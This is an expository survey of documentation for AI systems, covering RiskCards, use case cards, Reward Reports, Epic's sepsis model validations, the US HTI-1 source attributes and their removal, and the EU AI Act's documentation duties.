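Manual testing is expensive, and Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the cost could put off small teams, but they argue that openly shared cards spread the work across many users. Reading harmful text for hours also takes a psychological toll on assessors, which protective measures can only partly prevent. Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues found that most documentation also depends on manual work, with 78% of the 39 proposals they reviewed relying on people to fill in the documents by hand. They attribute practitioners' reluctance to use such checklists to the tedium of gathering the information and to doubts that the checklists work.

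Derczynski and colleagues still reject fully automatic scoring. Classifiers make mistakes, work best in languages with plenty of data, and reflect their makers' definitions of harm, as Perspective did. They also become outdated. Some tools marked every message containing "toot" as profane, which became a problem on the social network Mastodon, where users called their posts toots. Assessors who see only a score also stop learning how the model fails.

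The clearest evidence that anyone uses RiskCards comes from garak, an automated testing tool. The OECD's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes this open-source program from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sends a language model many test prompts and checks the answers for faults. One of its modules consists of tests based on RiskCards. Its documentation repeats the advice that not every risk applies to every system, but the program cannot determine which risks matter to a surgery.

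One card concerns models that present themselves as human. To detect this, garak searches the answer for first-person pronouns, so it would presumably count "I am a computer program, not a person" as a failure. The search is fast and consistent, but it leaves out the human judgement that Derczynski and colleagues designed the cards for.

Another worry is that people could fill cards with harms they have only imagined, so each card must include a credible citation or a clear scenario showing how the harm would come about. Derczynski and colleagues drew their first set from 13 earlier works and left out risks that these works mentioned but did not substantiate. This caution causes delay, because they are willing to add a card once somebody has documented the harm, which is too late to help the first people who suffer it.

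Cards can also go out of date, and nobody owns a risk the way a company owns a model. Derczynski and colleagues therefore put the cards in a public repository and gave up their rights to them, so that anyone can edit, split or replace them. They concede that this relies on enough people taking part. Ecosyste.ms' *Language Model Risk Cards*, an index entry for the repository, lists 30 stars (a kind of bookmark), eight copies made by other users, and no open issues. These figures do not suggest a busy community, although people could be using the cards in ways the figures don't capture.

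Derczynski and colleagues themselves raise two further objections to risk cards. Malicious users could learn from the sample prompts, which is another reason for including few examples and keeping the models anonymous. Companies could also treat a completed set of cards as a substitute for fixing anything. The researchers reply that documenting a risk does not mitigate it, but that people need to understand a risk before they can tackle it.

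They do not fully answer who should do the assessment. One company may release a model, a second may retrain it and upload the result, and a third may use that version for customer support. They do not assign the duty to any of the three, and say only that careful documentation should accompany models with many users or risky applications, such as mental health.

### A card for each use

A RiskCards assessment may describe the application in only a sentence or two. In *Use case cards*, Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a document that is entirely about the application.

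Each card has a diagram and a table. Both adapt the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation that software engineers have used for over 25 years to show what a program should do. In the diagram, a rectangle marks the system's boundary. Ovals inside the rectangle represent the system's functions, blue for those that use AI and white for the others. Stick figures outside it represent actors, which can be people, groups or other machines, and lines connect them to the functions they take part in.

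The table begins with the intended purpose, which covers the context of use, the function and any of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals that it serves. The next three fields are the type of product, whether it is a safety component, and the application area. The card includes them because the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, ties a system's legal obligations to its purpose. The card has no field for the risk level, so the reader works it out from these fields.

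The main example is a smartphone app that describes the surroundings to people with visual impairments. The user wears goggles with a camera and presses a button to take a picture. A synthetic voice then describes the scene, including objects, any text on signs, and people. If the user has registered a friend's face, the app names the friend.

| Field | Entry for the scene narrator |
|---|---|
| Context of use | The app is installed, and the user wears the goggles and has registered some familiar faces |
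| Type of product | Software |
| Safety component | No, because it assists the user but does not perform a safety function |
| Application areas | Social assistance; remote biometric identification |
| Primary actor | A person with a visual impairment |
| Other people affected | Familiar people and strangers who appear in the picture |
| Main course | The steps by which the AI components analyse the picture |
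| Extensions | If the picture is poor, the app asks for another |
| Open issues | Only for people with visual impairments; the provider keeps no pictures and does not use the information for marketing |

Drawing the diagram made the role of face recognition obvious. The draft law classed remote biometric identification as high-risk, but not social assistance. A provider who wanted to avoid the stricter rules would therefore have to remove the feature that names friends. A card can thus influence a product's design if someone fills it in early enough, but the card also gives the provider a reason to describe the product as narrowly as possible.

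The card doesn't include how often the app names the wrong person or whose faces its recogniser was trained on. The template has no fields for training data, error rates, or a link to a datasheet or model card. Someone choosing the app would also need those documents.

The format's strength is that the same technology gets a different card for each use. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language*, Hupont and Gómez (2022) described a camera that takes a picture when everyone in a group is smiling. The card lists its application area as entertainment and leisure, and its misuses as monitoring or manipulating people's emotions, for instance at work.

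Hupont and Gómez had in mind a real office in Beijing where workers had to smile at a camera to get through the front doors, change the temperature or print a document. Their managers wanted a cheerful workplace, but some workers felt manipulated. The camera maker's use case card could not stop an employer from doing this, but it would make clear that this was outside the intended use and that the employer needed a new card listing the workers among the people affected. A model card for the smile detector could be the same for both uses.

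The draft law defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider has in mind, so the provider is the natural author of the card. The provider can describe the steps the system should follow, but may know little about the customer's premises or staff. Listing misuses also depends heavily on experience. For the smile camera, Hupont and Gómez could draw on a news report, but the first camera maker to write a card would have had to guess how the system might be misused.

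### How the use case card took shape

Two policy experts and three scientific officers from the Commission designed the 2024 version in a two-day workshop with an outside specialist in UML and user experience. After a three-hour tutorial, they compared ordinary UML tables with the information the draft law required. The tables already covered most of it, and the group added fields for product type, safety component, application area and Sustainable Development Goals. They then converted the tutorial's three examples into cards and wrote two new ones.

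Next, 11 scientists who advise on EU digital policy read three finished cards and filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated the cards somewhat easy to understand (4.1 out of 5) and fairly informative about the risk level (3.8). Five thought an important field was missing, and three would have removed a field.

Several participants had trouble with UML, and some could not tell the "system" from its "use cases". Hupont and colleagues reply that most software companies already know the notation and that the table, which participants found clear, matters more than the diagram. This is a reasonable answer for developers, but less reassuring for a surgery manager or a member of the public, whom the cards are also supposed to help.

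One participant questioned the field for Sustainable Development Goals. Hupont and colleagues kept it because it might encourage providers to think about how their product contributes to those goals. But the field records only positive contributions, so a provider could use it mainly for self-praise.

The participants, who all already knew something about the AI Act, rated how useful the cards seemed. They did not have to write one, and the questionnaire did not test whether different readers would assign the same risk level. Hupont and colleagues planned a second round with providers and users, and an online registry of cards. The filled-in cards they present are their own and the workshop's, so they do not show whether a company would write one for a real product.

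### Services, tasks and systems that keep changing

Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) proposed IBM's FactSheets for AI services, an earlier attempt to document more than a model. The supplier describes the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, including where the data came from, and the customer reads the sheet before deciding whether to trust the service. The supplier can describe the service's components and tests better than anyone else.

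A FactSheet covers use, but Hupont and colleagues find its questions, such as "What is the intended use of the service output?", too general. They also judge that the published examples lack the detail needed to settle legal questions. The examples in the original FactSheet paper describe two fictitious services, so they illustrate the format but don't show how a supplier would handle awkward facts about a real service.

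Saif Mohammad's *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) proposes a document that covers a whole task, such as recognising emotions, rather than a particular product. An ethics sheet sets out the assumptions hidden in how researchers usually define the task and in their choices of data, methods and evaluation. The smile detector's model card included a warning against using it to detect emotions, and an ethics sheet could cover the more basic question of whether anyone can read emotions from a face.

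Researchers who know a task well can write such a sheet before anyone builds a product. The sheet can discuss the field's usual datasets, but it cannot replace a datasheet for a particular one. It also cannot describe a particular place of use, because it covers the task wherever people carry it out. Mohammad provided a template and one worked example, on emotion recognition. He cautioned that a single sheet does not represent the whole community's views, so a task might need several. RiskCards, which he co-wrote, allow for competing cards on the same harm for the same reason.

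All these documents can go out of date, but the problem is worst for systems that developers keep updating after release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Lambert, 2022) introduces a document for such systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from a score, or reward, for how well it did. If the reward is a poor measure of what people want, the system may get better at the wrong thing.

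A Reward Report records what a system is optimising for and what its designers have assumed, and they revise it as the system changes. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes two of its six sections. "Optimization intent" covers the measures of success and how the system could fail. "Institutional interface" covers the outside organisations the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them. The paper also argues that the format suits systems that do not formally use reinforcement learning, as long as they take in data from their surroundings to pursue a goal.

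For such systems, the place of use becomes a source of training data. If a company retrained a speech recogniser on calls to a surgery in Barnsley, the original data statement would no longer describe all the speakers in the training data. A Reward Report could record the change and the reason for it. The designers would still need a new data statement for the calls, and the surgery would have to tell them who was calling and what had gone wrong.

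Gilbert and Lambert's example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. A single example can show that the format works in principle, but it is harder to establish whether designers would keep a report current for years. Without revisions, a report meant to be a living document becomes as outdated as any other.

### Four cards for a bicycle factory

Few of these proposals document the data and the application together. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) does so with four linked cards. The team, from Fraunhofer research institutes, the University of Stuttgart and Audi, illustrated the cards with an invented bicycle manufacturer to keep their partner's information confidential.

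| Card | What it covers | In the bicycle example |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | The present situation, the problem, the proposed solution and its risks | Cameras check carbon-fibre frames for defects |
| Data | Origin, collection, labelling, limits and fit with real conditions | Photographs from the factory and a service partner |
| Model | Choice of model, performance and tests in real conditions | A model that sorts frames into defective and sound |
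| Operation | Monitoring, staff training, responsibilities and who can overrule the AI | Workers can change the model's verdict |

The use case card comes first. In it, developers describe how people do the job now, list past incidents in similar applications, and explain why a method without AI would not be good enough. Brajovic and colleagues added this last requirement after talks with certification bodies. It means developers should choose a simpler method unless they have a sound reason not to. Looking up past incidents also helps developers base their list of risks on evidence rather than speculation.

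The example does not set a high standard for justifying the chosen method over the alternatives. The manufacturer writes that rule-based algorithms "may not yield the necessary confidence", but does not report that anyone tried one. It gives better reasons against the other options, saying that medical-style CT scans of every frame would cost too much and that manual inspection takes too long and bores the staff.

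The manufacturer expects to make about 5,000 carbon frames a year, and inspectors found 300 defective ones in the first year. The manufacturer wants the model to catch more than 99% of defects, with more than 90% of its warnings correct. If there were 300 defective frames again, a model that performed at those rates would miss at most three, and workers would recheck about 330 frames instead of all 5,000.

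Checking whether the model meets the first target would be difficult. The plan includes a CT scan of every hundredth frame, or about 50 a year, of which only about three would be defective. Three is far too few to show whether the model misses one defect in a hundred or one in ten. A missed defect could injure a cyclist, which the use case card lists as a danger.

The data card builds on datasheets and Google's Data Cards, but also requires developers to explain why the data match the conditions of use, or why they don't have to. This requirement matters a great deal for emergent bias. Datasheets and data statements leave the comparison to the reader, whereas the writer of a data card can make it because they already know the use case.

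In the example, the manufacturer photographed its own frames straight after production. To include more defects, it added 200 pictures of damaged frames that a service partner had received from customers. Used frames may look different from new ones. A model could also learn to recognise the partner's pictures instead of the defects, since they all show damaged frames. The manufacturer tried to limit such differences by using the same type of camera and similar lighting, and by checking that the pictures looked alike. Someone reading both the data card and the use case card could see why these precautions mattered and ask whether they were enough.

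The manufacturer can complete all four cards because it has the data, commissions the model and runs the factory. In South Yorkshire, QuantumLoopAI would have to supply most of the data and model cards, while each surgery would know more about the present situation, the staff and the callers. The scheme names a contact person and the groups involved, but QuantumLoopAI and the surgery would have to agree who writes what.

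The four cards also take considerable work to complete, as they contain dozens of entries. Brajovic and colleagues argue that the cards are easier to follow than a guideline of more than 100 pages because they are organised by stage of development rather than type of risk. They also argue that developers can update a card when the data or model changes. The operation card helps with these updates because it requires developers to monitor incoming data for changes and set a maintenance schedule.

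Brajovic and colleagues interviewed certification experts, developers and employees affected by AI, and tried the cards on three use cases. The employees mainly wanted to take part in development and to understand the system's decisions, so every card has a field for describing how affected people were involved, "if feasible". The researchers changed the cards based on the trials, but did not measure whether the resulting systems were safer or whether developers kept using the cards.

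## Documentation of clinical prediction tools in the United States

The invented bicycle manufacturer could fill in all four cards because it used the model in its own factory. A hospital that buys a prediction tool controls only the setting where the tool is used, and depends on the supplier for information about the model. In the United States, the supplier is often the company that provides the hospital's electronic patient records. One such company, Epic Systems, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

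### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%.

Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's internal documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

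The number of alerts depends on the threshold, the score at which the software warns staff. Michigan Medicine used a threshold within the range that Epic suggested, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), according to a summary by the NHLBI, a federal health research institute. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays (roughly 6,900), and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. The researchers also wrote that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

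Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. The researchers used diagnostic criteria from two federal health agencies, whereas Epic had relied on billing codes. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

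A good description of the model could have given a hospital this definition in advance, along with the model's inputs, which included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to help. Wong and colleagues give both the definition and the antibiotic input as possible reasons for the poor results.

Epic could not have documented in advance how many alerts its sepsis model would produce at Michigan Medicine, or how many cases it would miss there. Results from other hospitals would not have provided those figures either, because the model's performance varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that independent tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matched the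 top of Epic's range.

### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained model that uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A document about "the Epic sepsis model" is therefore of little use unless it gives the version.

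Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, which had each tuned it on their own past patients. The original model ran silently in the background for comparison. Version 2 did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

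| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

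Epic's own figures for version 2, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86, this time close to the independent ones. They would still have been a poor guide to choosing a threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

The bottom row of the table shows why a hospital needs local knowledge to interpret a developer's warning. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Any hospital can read this advice, but how much it matters depends on how fast the hospital draws blood and gets results, which Epic does not control. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score, three times the share at Emory.

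The tuning makes version 2 harder to document. Epic can describe the method and the inputs, but each hospital's copy has been tuned on data from different patients. The hospital would have to supply part of any complete account of the training data.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge the limits of what they tested. Their definition of sepsis counts only patients who received antibiotics and had a sample sent to the laboratory, so it leaves out untreated sepsis. An alert may also have prompted a doctor to order the antibiotics and the laboratory test, which would make the model look more accurate. Every site had tuned the model, so the study does not show how it performs untuned. The study also did not examine whether fewer patients died.

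Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

Even the results of a local test can go out of date. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose sharply across 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, which nobody writing documentation in 2019 could have predicted.

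### The same accuracy on two wards

Sepsis alerts, like the smile detector's reports, are wrong more often where what they detect is rare. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of those without it unflagged (its specificity). Two wards with 1,000 patients each use the model.

| | 10% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
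| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| Other patients | 900 | 990 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 8% |

In general, if *p* is the share of patients who are ill,

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}.$$

A model card that reported 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be accurate for both a ward where 10% of patients have the condition and a ward where 1% do. Half of the alerts would be false on the first ward and 11 of every 12 on the second, where staff might soon stop looking at them. The developer cannot put the correct share of false alerts in the card without knowing the condition's prevalence, which varies between hospitals and between wards.

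Sensitivity and specificity can change from place to place as well. In Oregon, version 2 had a specificity of 88% at the chosen threshold, and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, where the same specificity would have meant that only about 8% of flagged patients developed it. The actual figure was 20%, because specificity there was 96%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside the hospital, which was more common at MetroHealth. A hospital therefore needs its own rate of illness and its own test results for the model to know how likely an alert is to be correct.

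### The source attributes

The federal government brought documentation of clinical prediction tools into most hospitals through its certification scheme for patient record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the scheme. Developers take part voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. By 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified software, according to ONC figures in the Federal Register (2025).

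ONC proposed the HTI-1 certification rules in April 2023 and issued the final version in January 2024. The rules cover "predictive decision support interventions", meaning technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. As the law firm Mintz explains in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers do not have to include such tools in their software. Developers that do include them must give users enough information to judge whether the tools are fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

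Since January 2025, developers have had to provide 31 pieces of information, called source attributes (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). ONC also calls them a model card, although they are far more detailed than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues intended. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What the attributes cover |
|---|---|
| Output | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, and what it produces |
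| Intended use | The purpose, patients and users, and the tool's role in a decision |
| Cautioned uses | Tasks, situations and patient groups to avoid; known risks and limits |
| Training data | Which patients the data include, how representative they are, and how relevant the data are to the intended setting |
| Fairness | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| External validation | Where, by whom and on whose data the tool was tested beyond its original source |
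| Performance | Validity and fairness in the original and external data; studies of patients' outcomes |
| Maintenance | How often the tool is checked and updated; validity and fairness in local data |

The entry on relevance, like the data card in the bicycle example, requires the developer to compare the training data with a setting. But the developer can use the setting they have in mind and give every customer the same text. The entries on local data require someone to test the tool on the hospital's own patients.

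HTI-1 did not require external validation or local testing. A developer without such results could mark those entries as unavailable. Michigan Medicine could have used the attributes to learn where Epic had tested its model, but they would not have shown that the model missed 67% of cases.

A company that has its record software certified must supply the attributes for any predictive tool it provides as part of that software, including tools made by others. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the descriptions must be in plain language and available to users directly, by clicking through, or by following a link. The software must also let selected users at the hospital record and change attributes. A hospital could add its own test results, or a warning about a particular ward, to the developer's description. The earlier forms of documentation mostly have one author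 or let the parties agree on who writes what.

Coverage is weaker for tools that a hospital builds itself or buys separately. The record software has fields for their attributes, but the software's developer does not have to fill them in. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* notes that ONC also dropped a plan to make the software indicate clearly when such information was unavailable. Staff might therefore see a risk score in a patient's record with no sign that its documentation was missing.

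### The decision to remove them

In December 2025, less than a year after the attributes became compulsory, ONC proposed to "fully remove" them. The proposal, known as HTI-5 and outlined in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Landi notes in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) that the final rule of October 2026 was considerably more cautious. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged.

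This caution did not extend to the source attributes. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date, or manage the risks of their predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office GAO, gives the rule's effective date as December 28, 2026, so the old requirements still apply until then.

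ONC gave four reasons in its proposal, and the California Department of Justice (2026) contested them in a February letter. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened or edited one. California replied that hospitals had told its investigators how much they needed clear information from suppliers.

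Both sides' evidence is limited. The requirement was new when ONC wrote its proposal, and a lack of public evidence does not show that nobody used the attributes. California's evidence comes from an inquiry that began in August 2022, before the attributes existed. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on suppliers' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and knew little about how the models worked. This shows a need for information, but not that source attributes meet it.

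A better reply is that the attributes are mainly for the people who buy tools and check their safety. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some of them made this point. The point seems right, because a nurse on a night shift has no time to study the training data of a sepsis model. A committee can do so once, before the hospital switches the model on, and work out what share of the alerts will be false.

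ONC's other reasons were that the expected benefits had not appeared, that competing technology companies in healthcare faced no such requirement, and that removing the burden would encourage innovation. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, although it could equally justify extending the requirement to those companies. The government estimates savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, of which the attributes are one part. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC expects developers to use the time they save to support hospitals' particular technical needs.

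ONC also maintains that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of the prediction tools in patient records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which would leave only the discrimination rule to cover them at the federal level. The EU, by contrast, is phasing in documentation requirements for high-risk systems.

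California's letter includes two cases of bias that help show how the attributes could be useful. In one, hospitals and insurers chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that treated high medical costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients tend to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. An accurate description of the output would have shown that the score was based on costs, and a careful reader might have noticed the risk of bias.

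In the other case, the University of California San Francisco used a model to predict which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. The clinics ended up double-booking poor and marginalised patients more often. Here much of the harm came from how the clinics used the prediction. If they had offered those patients a reminder or a lift instead, the same model might have helped them. The attribute on a tool's role in decisions could have prompted somebody to think about this, but the developer would have needed to know the clinics' plans.

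Industry opinion is divided. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health record software, welcomed much of the final rule, though its brief statement does not mention the attributes. According to TechTarget, WEDI, another industry group, had opposed the changes to decision support. It also warned that developers might leave their products unchanged at first and then drop features that certification no longer required.

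Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requesting them again with every model update. A large hospital group may well manage this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can assess the answers, so it probably stands to lose the most.

### The Coalition for Health AI's applied model card

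Hospitals can request documentation using the applied model card, a template from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The card covers much of the same information as the source attributes in a shorter format, including the intended use and workflow, the target patients, cautioned uses, known risks and biases, the development data, and measures of usefulness, fairness and safety. "Applied" means that the card describes a tool for a particular healthcare task rather than a general-purpose model.

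The developer fills in the card, so it has the same limits as other documents written by suppliers. The workflow entry can describe how staff are meant to respond to a sepsis alert, but not whether a particular ward has enough nurses to do so. A hospital would need to add its own sepsis rate, its alert threshold and its results from testing the tool.

According to the California Department of Justice, CHAI has introduced the card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. The department also cites a March 2025 CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. The respondents were members of CHAI, an organisation devoted to the responsible use of AI, and they could rate transparency as important without acting on it. The survey is therefore weak evidence that hospitals read the cards or buy different tools because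 of them.

A completed card may also be inaccurate. California mentions a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims to hospitals about its products. A buyer can check some entries by testing the tool on records of its own past patients before putting it into use.

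## Documentation duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union is phasing in documentation rules for many kinds of AI just as the United States drops its rules for clinical prediction tools. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on providers, who build systems, and deployers, who use them. The most demanding duties concern high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including education and credit scoring.

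Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

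Even after 2027, many high-risk systems will have no documentation of this kind. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, and a system counts as on the market once the provider has sold the first unit of that model. A company that makes its first sale in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to new customers without this documentation. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030.

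### One system, several authors

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented exam proctoring system called Proctify, which would generally count as high-risk. It analyses webcam video of students taking online exams and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. When it finds some, it alerts a human supervisor, who decides what to do. The provider trained the model on its own dataset and knows of several weaknesses. Proctify may be less accurate for students with darker skin. It also raises more false alarms for students who wear glasses and makes more mistakes about students whose health or disability affects how their faces move.

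The table follows the problem with glasses through the documents the Act requires, with a public university as the deployer. The entries in the last column are illustrations.

| Document | Author | Reader | What it could contain about glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities and certification bodies | How many people in the training videos wear glasses, and the error rates for them |
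| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | University | A warning about false alarms, and advice on checking them |
| Logs (Article 26) | Software; the university keeps them | University, and authorities if they investigate | The time of every alarm |
| Notice to students (Article 26) | University | Students | Probably nothing, only that the university uses an AI system |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | University | Market surveillance authority | The risk of false accusations, and how students can complain |

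### What the provider records

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act covers the data that providers use for training and testing. Providers must consider where the data came from, how they were labelled, what they are supposed to represent, which biases could lead to discrimination, and what is missing. For personal data, providers must also consider why the data were originally collected.

Article 10 also requires the data to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use. Proctify's provider might need videos of students in dim bedrooms with cheap webcams, including some who look out of the window while thinking, because footage of actors in a studio would not reflect that setting well. The provider must therefore compare the data with the setting, but only as far as the intended purpose requires, and the provider defines that purpose.

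Looking for bias often requires information on ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such information to find and correct bias if no other data would do and they protect the information and delete it afterwards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers. A university could therefore check whether Proctify wrongly flags disabled students more often than other students, though the permission does not require it to.

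Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the required contents and mentions datasheets by name. The provider must describe the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how the data were selected, labelled and cleaned. Other entries cover the people the system is intended for, its accuracy for specific groups, signed and dated test reports, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

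Annex IV covers labelling procedures but does not specifically require information about the annotators. This could matter for Proctify, since someone presumably decided which glances looked suspicious. A data statement would include the annotators' backgrounds, and a provider could add one to the technical documentation.

Existing forms of documentation cover parts of what the Act requires. Golpayegani and colleagues recount an earlier comparison of six well-known approaches, in which IBM's FactSheets covered the most, followed by model cards and an OECD classification framework. Datasheets covered data well but not the rest of the system. A later review of 36 approaches found that they lacked a full account of the system and its context of use. Annex IV describes most items only in general terms, and in 2024 Golpayegani and colleagues knew of no European standard in preparation that would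 fill in the details. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has since published a *Technical documentation guideline*.

They also foresee practical difficulties. A provider that buys a dataset or a model needs its supplier to explain how people labelled the data, which the supplier may regard as confidential. The Act now requires the two to agree in writing on what information the supplier will share, with an exception for most free and open-source components. Some facts about the place of use may become known only after deployment, when the first version of the documentation already exists. It can also be unclear which later changes to the system are large enough to require a new assessment.

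### What the deployer receives and adds

The university receives instructions for use, but does not automatically receive the technical documentation. Article 13 requires these instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. Much like a model card combined with an operating manual, they must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it, risks from foreseeable misuse, and how people should oversee the system.

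Two of the entries that matter most for bias, performance for specific groups and information about the input, training and test data, apply only "when appropriate". Proctify's provider would struggle to justify leaving out the false alarms for students with glasses, because they are a known limitation. It could more easily decide that the university did not need to know where the people in the training videos came from.

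*Article 26* requires deployers to follow these instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system, tell the provider about problems where relevant, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Few of these duties involve documentation. The main records are the automatic logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months if they control them. The logs could show that Proctify raised 40 alarms in one exam, but not how many of the 40 students were cheating.

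A fuller account of the place of use comes from the fundamental rights impact assessment in *Article 27*. Before first using the system, the deployer describes:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks to them, taking into account the provider's instructions
- how people will oversee the system
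- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and must update the assessment if it finds that the circumstances have changed. A university could use the assessment to record that many of its students live in shared flats, or that it allows disabled students to take breaks. Such facts would be hard for Proctify's provider to know.

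Many deployers do not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A company that runs exams for a private professional certificate could be exempt. Systems that are high-risk only under the product rules are also exempt. Deployers can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one from the provider, but a university that copies the provider's text loses most of the benefit of describing its own students.

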